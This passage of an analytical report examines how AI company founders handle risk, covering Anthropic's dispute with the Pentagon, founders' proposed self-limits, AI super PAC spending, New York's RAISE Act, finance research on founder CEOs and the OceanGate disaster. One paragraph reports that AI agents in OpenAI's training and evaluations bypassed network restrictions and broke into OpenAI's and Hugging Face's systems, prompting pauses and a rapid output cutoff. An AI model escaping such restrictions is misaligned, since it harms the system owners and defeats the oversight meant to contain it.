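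Founder control may have contributed to the refusal, but it is hard to say how much. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, and some investors voiced concern. A chief executive whom investors could easily remove might have given in. But Anthropic disclosed the founders' voting majority only months later, in its prospectus, so those votes may not have protected Amodei in February. The two restrictions were also long-standing company policy, and a hired chief executive might have kept them too.

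Amodei's refusal had less effect than Musk's changes to Grok. Musk could change what the public saw without anyone else's agreement, but Amodei could withhold only Anthropic's product, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". If he was right, his refusal mainly changed which company's model the military would use.

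### Founders' proposals to limit themselves

In September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its most capable systems more slowly. He promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's work. Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty these founders share, which is that each can slow only his own company.

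Musk and Hassabis made no commitments in these replies. Amodei and Altman promised access, which lets evaluators find problems and issue warnings but not stop a project. Amodei thought a broad global agreement unlikely and said that companies in democracies feel they must stay ahead of China. Financial pressure also discourages restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company needs fast-growing sales to pay for such agreements.

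Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations had bypassed network restrictions and broken into parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

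After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

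The pauses show that a frontier company can stop work while its competitors continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the authority to stop work unproven until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation, and OpenAI has now used its own. But OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, so the pauses are little evidence of what would happen if outsiders wanted a halt that its leaders opposed.

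On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to The Next Web, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity falls from 4 to 2, for example, when the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word rises from one quarter to one half.

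Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous. Kaplan objected to the measure, but a better one would still need someone to check the results and penalise a company that broke the agreement.

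None of these offers gives an outsider the power to stop a company, though governments sometimes have that power already. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order was binding, but without published reasons, outsiders could not judge whether it made anyone safer. In June, Amodei argued that the government should have a more general power to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

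### Developers or deployers

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. His complaint raises the wider question of whether the developer or the deployer should have the final say on high-impact uses of AI. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, a bank or an army.

Wang would let developers keep strong powers to hold back models with dangerous abilities, but would give deployers the final say over particular actions, such as sending out confidential data or altering a live computer system. A deployer knows its contracts, its legal duties and the people involved. It also has to answer for the result, so Wang warns that a developer with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

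In Wang's reading, official guidance from the United States, Singapore and Japan gives much of the responsibility to deployers, while European law puts more of it on developers but keeps separate duties for deployers. This is evidence of what governments have preferred, but it doesn't show which arrangement prevents more harm.

A case from 2025 supports Wang's concern about context. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts because its safeguards were designed for the general public. Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

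However, developers have their own knowledge of a model because they can compare its behaviour across many tests and customers, whereas a deployer may discover a rare failure only when it happens. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons relied partly on this kind of knowledge, since he was describing what his company's product could not yet do reliably.

An army can plan around a restriction it knows about in advance, but it cannot safely wait for a supplier's permission during an attack. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policies. A developer can defend its limits more easily when the contract sets them beforehand and leaves the chief executive nothing to decide during an operation.

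Wang's principle that authority should go to whoever bears the consequences works best when the deployer suffers most of the harm, as when a bank loses its own money. It works poorly for surveillance and weapons, where the people watched or killed are neither developers nor deployers. Under Lin's ruling, Anthropic may refuse to sell for these uses and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, which protects both sides of the contract. Other people are protected only if every capable supplier refuses or the law forbids the use. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had not yet been adapted to AI.

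## How founders influence the laws that would bind them

Founders who think the law is out of date can try to change it. They donate to political campaigns, lobby through their companies, meet officials, testify as experts and occasionally work in government. Company law leaves regulators to deal with most harm to outsiders, so outsiders have little protection left if founders can weaken the regulations. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry obtains rules that put its interests ahead of the public's.

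### Personal gifts and company money

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It can run advertisements supporting candidates who share its donors' views and attacking those who do not. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but many of the nonprofits that work alongside them do not have to.

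The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.3 million received in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000.

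The Andreessen Horowitz gift is hard to classify as personal or company money. The firm paid it, but the filing attributes half to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Citation Needed's tracker lists another $12.5 million from each man in February 2026. By the end of March, the super PAC had raised $75.54 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and those two men and the Brockmans accounted for 99% of it.

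Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and was its largest donor in 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). OpenAI has tried to distance itself from such gifts, saying that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argues that the company left out the role of Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, in setting up the Leading the Future network.

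Brockman later told staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes this to pressure from employees. If that is right, staff restrained a founder's use of his own money, over which OpenAI's board had no authority.

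Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards and has ties to super PACs in both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates. Anthropic (2026) later said that both gifts were solely for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence elections. Such a restriction may have a limited effect, because a group that had planned to spend $20 million of its own money on education could use the gift for that work and spend its own money on elections.

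*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). The group does not disclose its donors, so outsiders know about Anthropic's gifts only because Anthropic announced them.

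Leading the Future's finances are also partly hidden. NOTUS reported that the network raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, well over twice the amount in the super PAC's own filing. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits such as Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

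### What the money achieved in November 2026

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 cycle, and much of it went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety bill, and Public First supported him. The table shows that race and some of the closest contests in November, with figures from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

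| Race | Source of the money | Position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| New York 12th, June primary | Leading the Future | Against Alex Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, June primary | Public First | For Bores | $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
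| Montana 1st | Leading the Future's Republican arm | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future's Democratic arm | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First's Republican arm | For Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's Republican arm | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

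Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent mocked the industry's support for Graham with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A group can make its record look better by backing candidates who are expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats in the autumn. Such spending may earn a legislator's goodwill, but it hardly changes who sits in Congress.

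Election results also don't show the effect of threats. If a legislator drops a bill to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising, the donors get what they want without spending anything. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from this fear, and that their losses in November have weakened it. The same may now be true of AI money, though nobody has counted how many bills legislators have held back.

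### Lobbying and New York's RAISE Act

Companies that lobby offer officials technical advice, suggested wording and early warning of objections. Federal lobbying reports list the lobbyists, the money spent and the bills discussed, but not which officials the lobbyists met or what changes the company wanted. Comparing companies' public requests with successive versions of a bill can provide some of the missing information.

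New York's legislature passed Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train their most advanced models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly criticised the bill that month. He said its key terms were too broad and companies might face multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he considered a real risk to smaller firms. He also thought 72 hours was too little time to report a safety incident. Andreessen Horowitz and business groups opposed the bill more broadly. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target.

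Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill with text modelled on California's SB 53. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, she signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. They kept the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result and called for a federal law.

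The amended law therefore included the smaller fines and the exemption for smaller companies that Clark wanted, but not the longer deadline. This does not prove that he or Anthropic caused these changes. Most of them could be explained by Hochul's stated wish to match California's rules alone. Other companies and business groups had made similar complaints. Trump had also threatened legal action against state AI laws days before she signed, which gave her another reason to avoid an unusually strict one. Records of who proposed each amendment, and when, would be better evidence of Clark's influence than the similarity between the amendments and what he wanted.

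Removing the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was the largest concession to the industry. Companies must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but their leaders still judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

### The campaign to override state laws

A single federal law could undo all such state bills. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

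Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national rulebook in November 2026. Public First opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). The two groups disagree partly about what would replace the state laws. A strict national standard could protect people in states without an AI law, while a weak one would remove protections in states that have one.

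The November elections made a weak standard harder to pass. Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), although Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties. Both sides have also spent money on state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, 2026), so donors can still try to stop state laws before they pass.

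### Musk's months in government

Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, then led the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting effort, from January to May 2025. He gave the administration money, publicity and staff from his companies, and gained influence over agencies that regulate those companies. He served as an unpaid special government employee, a temporary status that let him file his financial disclosure confidentially. The public therefore could not inspect the form meant to reveal his conflicts of interest, although it could read about his campaign gifts in detail.

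The clearest effects were on agencies' staff. As part of Musk's cost-cutting, the government dismissed about 20 people in February 2025 from a Food and Drug Administration office that reviews neurological devices, Reuters reported. Some had worked on applications from Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, which involved checking the safety of its product. Reuters' sources did not think the government had singled them out for that work, and the agency soon asked some of them to return.

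Musk's effect on AI law is much harder to identify. On his first day in office, Trump cancelled President Biden's main executive order on AI safety, but the Republican platform had already promised this in July 2024. Musk's presence in government at the time is therefore weak evidence that he caused the cancellation.

### Lunch at the White House

On 29 September 2026 Musk returned to the White House and sat at Trump's left at a lunch with other AI executives. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists Trump, Musk, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories of a voluntary agreement. The companies promised internal controls, independent external auditors and a board committee to review the findings. The agreement left open whether these steps would later become law, but Trump called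 it only "morally binding".

The president also gained from the agreement. He said the executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. Five weeks before an election, he could also present the industry as willing to police itself. The agreement is public, but the conversations that led to it are not. Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* reports that Amodei had a private dinner with Trump before the meeting and declined to discuss it.

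The effect on policy appears small so far. Some companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. On the same day, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). Amodei had asked for a slowdown and for government power to block dangerous models, but the agreement included neither. His access had also not ended the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The founders who wanted to avoid new legal limits got more of what they wanted, but Trump already agreed with them.

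### Testimony and the need for expertise

Testimony is the most open of these channels because the public can read what a founder asked for. In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous.

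Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the senators relied heavily on a witness with an interest in the answer. In 2023 he told them he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention his indirect stake.

Defenders of founders' involvement argue that lawmakers need technical knowledge, some of which exists only inside the companies. This is a good reason to question founders in public, but a weaker reason to rely on them, because legislatures can also hear from academics and former employees and require companies to give independent evaluators the data behind their claims.

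### How strong is the case for capture?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding test for claims of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone alleging capture should first explain what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's wishes, and that the industry's actions plausibly caused much of that shift.

The RAISE Act only partly meets this test. Removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases moved the law towards what the industry wanted, and I think it left the public less safe. But Hochul could reasonably value having the same rules as California, and the public evidence doesn't show how much company pressure changed her mind. The White House agreement more clearly fails the causation part of the test, because Trump already opposed strict regulation before the lunch.

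Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues more broadly that money distorts policy even when nobody can trace a vote to a particular donation. It reports that AI developers and a few leading figures donated more than $180 million before the midterms, and argues that such spending drowns out everyone else. The November results show that voters can resist this spending when they care about an issue, but they may be less able to when a committee is negotiating a definition that few people will read.

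Founders also have political rights. The campaign-finance group wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, but the constitutional principles behind that framework also protect criticism of the government, and Anthropic relied on them in its case against the Pentagon. The group also supports requiring nonprofits to name the large donors behind their election spending. This would leave founders free to argue their case while letting voters see who was paying.

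Some founders have asked for stricter rules. In August 2024 Musk supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI opposed and the governor later vetoed. But a strict rule can also help a large company by burdening its smaller rivals. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% of the revenue of one with $50 million. The RAISE Act limits that advantage by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from its main duties.

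## What company studies show about founders and risk

Altman, Musk and Amodei are too few and too unusual to show how founders in general handle risk. Economists have studied hundreds of listed companies, mostly by comparing share prices under founders with those under hired chief executives. Some found that founder-led companies have more volatile shares. In the 1990s these companies also earned more for investors, but neither volatility nor returns measure safety.

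### Why one decision-maker might produce extreme results

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) studied 336 of the largest American companies from 1992 to 1999, excluding financial firms and utilities. They used three signs of a powerful chief executive: having founded the company, being the only executive on the board, and holding other top titles. The chief executive was a founder in 9% of the yearly observations.

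For each month, the researchers estimated how far a company's shares should have moved given the market's movement, and compared this with the actual return. The average gap, up or down, was 6.5 percentage points. Under a founder it was 1.2 points wider, or 18.5%, after allowing for the company's size, age, debt and industry. In a second test, each company's returns over the whole period were about 22% more volatile under founders. Being the only executive on the board widened the monthly gap by 4.6%, and holding several titles had no clear effect on it.

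This doesn't require founders to be reckless. Pooling several people's estimates makes a mistaken release less likely, but it also makes decisions less extreme in both directions. Suppose the right budget for a project is $100 million, and each of five executives estimates it with a random error that has a standard deviation of $20 million. One executive deciding alone will miss by more than $30 million about 13% of the time. If the five average their estimates, a miss that large will happen less than 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

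Companies where a group makes the decisions also miss some exceptional successes. Companies with powerful chief executives had both the best and the worst share returns, so Adams and colleagues found no evidence that they did worse on average. That may satisfy an investor, who can own many such companies and offset the failures with the successes, but people harmed by one company's failure can't offset their losses this way.

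The effect of a powerful chief executive appeared almost entirely in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, such as machinery. There was almost no effect in industries that constrain managers more, such as petroleum. AI development probably belongs in the first group, since its products change quickly and few laws restrict them.

Volatility might also be the reason a founder is in charge, rather than the result. To test this, Adams and colleagues used whether a company's founders had died before 1992 and how many founders it had, since both affect whether a founder can be chief executive but should not otherwise affect share prices. With this method, the estimated effect on volatility was about four times as large. This supports their view that founders cause the volatility, but companies with dead founders tend to be old and may be less volatile for reasons that adjusting for age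 doesn't capture.

### Studies that found the opposite

Silveira and Barros (2012), in *Concentration of Power and Corporate Performance Variability*, report that Cheng (2008) and Bebchuk and colleagues (2008) later used similar methods on American companies but could not confirm the result. Bebchuk and colleagues found signs of the opposite pattern, which they attributed to dominant chief executives avoiding risk.

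Silveira and Barros also found less volatility under powerful leaders in their study of 204 French companies. They determined whether the chair or the chief executive was the real leader of each company, then scored that person's power using personal attributes and the way the board worked. They suggest that powerful leaders may be cautious because much of their wealth is in one company, they want to keep their position, or they feel committed to the company's long-term survival. Psychologists have also found that groups sometimes accept greater risks than their members would alone, because each member feels less to blame if things go wrong.

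Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, examined 3,180 acquisitions that American companies announced between 1996 and 2023. They measured how far the buyer's shares rose or fell, relative to what a standard market model predicted, in the five days around each announcement. Their power index gave a chief executive one point for each of five features:

- also chairing the board
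- at least about ten years in the job
- a large board
- relatively few independent directors
- strong takeover defences

An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with gains that were 5.7% smaller and losses that were 5.1% smaller. These effects are modest, with a typical gain of 5% shrinking to about 4.7%. The link was about twice as strong for deals announced during the financial crisis, when outcomes were especially uncertain.

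Gong and colleagues argue that chief executives with enough power to choose avoid the riskiest deals because a failed acquisition is visible enough to get them fired. This explanation may not apply to a founder whom nobody can dismiss. The index also leaves out whether the chief executive founded the company, and it counts a large board as a sign of the chief executive's power. A large board might moderate decisions because more people take part in them.

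The two American studies are less contradictory than they look, because they draw on the same economic theory, developed by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, but model different kinds of power. Adams and colleagues assume that a powerful chief executive can push a decision through despite opposition, which should make results more extreme. Gong and colleagues treat a powerful chief executive as an extra person who can reject a deal, which should make results less extreme. A founder with a majority of the votes has both kinds of power, so these studies cannot be used to predict which one a particular founder will use.

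### Are founders overconfident?

In *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident than Professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared the confidence of founders and hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. They looked at the tone of the executives' Twitter posts, the tone of their remarks on calls with investors, whether their earnings forecasts proved too high, and whether they kept share options they could have exercised at a profit. Founders appeared more confident on all four measures, and investors did not seem to take this into account.

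The tone of a chief executive's tweets is weak evidence of what they believe. Part of the job is to sound enthusiastic to customers, staff and investors, and private doubts would not appear in tweets. Founders may be better at sounding enthusiastic than other chief executives, or more used to it.

The options measure relies on an inference about why executives wait to exercise their options. An executive who has the right to buy shares at $10 when they trade at $30 can make $20 a share at once. Someone whose job and savings already depend on the company would usually do well to take the money, so waiting suggests that he or she expects the price to rise further. But a founder might also wait to delay a tax bill, to avoid alarming investors, or because he or she has information that other investors lack. Forecasts are better evidence because researchers can compare them with the company's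 later earnings, although bad luck can make a reasonable forecast look too high.

None of the four measures captures how dangerous founders think their products are, so founders could be overconfident about profits but realistic about accidents. If their optimism extends to danger, it would make the unilateralist's curse worse, because they would be more likely to overestimate the value of a release.

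### What shareholders earned

Founders who thought their shares were underpriced in the 1990s were often right. *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) followed 2,327 large American companies from 1992 to 2002. A founder was chief executive of 361 of them for at least part of that time. Fahlenbrach calculated what an investor would have earned by putting equal amounts into every founder-led company and updating the list each July.

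From July 1993 to December 2002, this portfolio returned 8.3% a year more than a benchmark that adjusted for market movements, company size, the ratio of book value to market value, and recent share-price trends. Without technology companies, the figure was 5.8%. The advantage was 4.4% a year in a separate test that compared companies with others in their industry and controlled for many more characteristics, including the chief executive's tenure and shareholding. That last estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 0.4% to 8.4%.

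Nobody has fully explained these returns. Investors can easily find out whether a founder runs a company, so if founders reliably improved performance, share prices should already have reflected it. Fahlenbrach considered whether investors had underestimated founders' profits or feared that founders would cheat them, and found little support for either. He thought founders' appetite for growth might have suited an unusually strong economy and could hurt companies in a weaker one. He also cited a study of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991 that found no overall advantage.

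Founders spent more on growth than their successors at the same companies. Their research and development spending was higher by about 23% of the average company's research and development budget, and their capital spending was higher by about 38% of the average, though the second estimate is less certain. At a company building a hazardous technology, a larger research budget could fund safety work or bring a dangerous product to market sooner.

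### How common dual-class companies are, and how they perform

Many founders run companies without extra votes. Adams and Ferreira, two of the researchers on the 2005 study, found that a founder was chief executive at 47% of companies that listed with unequal voting rights and at 38% of those that listed with equal ones. Listings with equal voting rights were much more common, so most founder-led companies had them.

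Estimates of how common dual-class listings are depend on which companies researchers count. For 2025, Adams and Ferreira give a figure of 35%, while Renaissance Capital, which tracks new listings and had counted 50 dual-class companies by the start of that autumn, gives 32%. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) separately counts operating companies, using the database Ritter maintains at the University of Florida.

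Adams and Ferreira started from Ritter's database but applied their own filters, so their percentage for 2025 may differ from his. They removed SPACs (shell companies that raise money to buy a business later), investment funds, companies whose shares traded at $5 or less, and companies that use a partnership structure called an UP-C. These choices have a large effect, as their figures for 2013 to 2025 show.

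| Listings counted by Adams and Ferreira, 2013–2025 | Number | Dual-class share |
|---|---:|---:|
| All listings | 2,664 | 41.6% |
| Without SPAC shells | 2,221 | 31.0% |
| With all filters applied | 1,716 | 25.9% |

Extra votes do not seem to keep founders in their jobs longer. Adams and Ferreira estimate that in the first ten years after listing, a founder spends 7.3 years as chief executive at a dual-class company and 7.1 years at one with equal votes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that how much founders can do while in charge may matter more than how long they stay.

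Evidence on the performance of dual-class companies is mixed. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste that paired 563 dual-class companies with similar companies with equal votes. At the end of their listing year, the market valued the dual-class companies at $3.20 for every dollar of assets on their books, against $2.81 for the others. Only companies run by relatively young founders had this advantage, and from the seventh year dual-class companies were worth less than their counterparts. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste concluded that these results support sunset clauses that end unequal voting after seven years or more.

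An earlier study of companies that listed in the 1990s found that investors valued dual-class companies less from the start. Adams and Ferreira think part of the difference between the studies' findings may be because fewer dual-class companies in the 1990s were founder-led technology firms. After reviewing the research, they still consider the evidence inconclusive on whether unequal votes raise or lower a company's value.

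### The companies missing from the data

Survivorship bias arises when researchers study only the companies that lasted. Suppose 100 founders gamble, and 20 of their companies grow tenfold while 80 fail. Another 100 companies are run by hired chief executives, and each doubles in size. Overall, each group has doubled the money it started with, but a researcher who looks only at surviving companies will see tenfold growth among the founders and miss the 80 failures.

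Adams and colleagues chose companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, and looked back to 1992. Their sample therefore left out any that collapsed before 1998. The researchers note that this probably hid some of the volatility they were looking for, so the true effect could be larger. Leaving out these companies would also make founders' average performance look better than it was.

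Fahlenbrach avoided part of the problem by choosing his portfolio each year from information investors had at the time, and by including the final returns of companies that left the stock market. Of the 372 founders he identified, 41% were still in charge at the end of the study period, 36% had handed over to someone else, 19% had led companies that were bought or merged, and 4% had led companies that went bankrupt or broke stock exchange rules. But he could include only companies that had already become large and publicly traded. Anthropic was still private when it refused the Pentagon's terms, so a study like his would have had no share price to judge the decision by.

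Selection bias is a separate problem, because founders and hired chief executives do not end up at companies by chance. Founders tend to stay at companies that are doing well and to leave, or lose their jobs, at those that are not. When Kalanick left as Uber's chief executive, any later harm from his decisions would have counted against his successor in a comparison of this kind. Founders are also more common in fast-changing industries, where share prices would be volatile whoever was in charge.

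### Why share prices cannot measure harm to outsiders

A company's share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $20 billion releases a product that earns $200 million but does $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and investors expect it to pay $50 million in compensation. The company gains $150 million, so its shares should rise by 0.75%, even though society is $800 million worse off. A study of returns would count this as a good decision. If investors didn't know about the damage, the shares would rise further.

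Share-price volatility is also a poor measure of danger. A founder's bet on an unpopular product may make the shares swing wildly without hurting anyone, and a company's share price may stay stable while its factory poisons a river.

Differences in the rate of rare disasters are also hard to detect in samples of this size. Suppose a company run by a hired chief executive has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster each year, and a founder-led company has twice that chance. Researchers would then expect about three disasters in the 1,468 company-years under founders in Fahlenbrach's data, compared with one or two if founders were no more dangerous. They could not reliably distinguish that difference from chance.

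Counts of product recalls, workplace injuries and pollution would be more useful, because these are common enough to compare and some of the people they harm are outside the company, but none of the studies described here uses them. Adams and Ferreira note that few papers on dual-class companies look beyond market value, and those they list mostly concern boards, debt, financial reporting and shareholder activism. This pattern reflects the priorities of finance researchers and doesn't show what specialists in public health or engineering have published.

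A good study would compare founders with hired chief executives in the same industry, adjust for how much each company produces, and follow safety records after a founder dies or leaves for reasons unrelated to performance. It would also need records that the company does not control, because a founder who discourages staff from reporting injuries could otherwise appear to run a safer company than one who encourages reporting.

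## Founder decisions in submersibles, blood testing, satellites and geoengineering

Unlike share prices, accident reports and court records can show what a founder knew, who objected and how the founder treated the objectors. Four technologies outside AI can be compared this way, though the records are much fuller for submersibles and blood testing than for satellites and geoengineering. For each, it helps to ask what the founder could decide alone, who objected, what happened to the objectors, which outside body had authority, and what finally stopped or changed the activity.

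### OceanGate

On 18 June 2023 OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing the company's co-founder, Stockton Rush, and the four other people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the deaths were preventable. OceanGate had not properly tested the carbon-fibre hull, and it kept diving after the hull showed signs of damage.

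Rush was OceanGate's chief executive, board secretary, chief pilot and main investor, and several employees regarded him as the safety officer too. The bylaws gave the board the usual authority over the company, and its six directors met regularly, but Rush controlled what they learned. OceanGate had advertised one former director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, as a source of regulatory expertise. He told investigators that he had no such expertise and could not recall any director disagreeing with a plan at a meeting.

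Under OceanGate's safety manual, Rush could not decide alone whether a dive went ahead, because a mission director had the power to change or cancel it. In July 2021, Rush was in the Titan about 3,800 metres down when the motors that dropped its weights failed. The mission director repeatedly told him to release the whole weight tray and surface. Rush refused because OceanGate had no spare tray and losing this one might disrupt later expeditions. He proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until metal fittings corroded and released the emergency weights. He gave up this plan only when those aboard dropped weights without losing the tray.

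On 18 January 2018, David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, submitted an inspection report listing 26 components that needed attention, and said OceanGate should not use the submersible in trials until it had dealt with them. The next day Rush told him and other managers that Lochridge's idea of the right way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired him four days later.

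Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer who no longer handled such cases, and a later forensic search found that the message never arrived. OceanGate then sued Lochridge, accusing him of giving confidential information to OSHA. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation. In December 2018, Lochridge withdrew the complaint, exhausted by the legal fight.

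More than 20 submersible specialists also signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow established industry practice. He called the person who initiated it to talk about it, but carried on as before.

OceanGate's director of engineering had more success. In the spring of 2019 he refused to approve dives to the Titanic in the first hull, and Rush agreed to more tests. On 29 May a pilot shone a torch behind the hull's lining and found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate blamed its support ship for the expedition's cancellation and did not tell customers or regulators about the crack. In July it fired the engineer, who recalled Rush saying that board members thought one of the two men had to go and that it would not be Rush.

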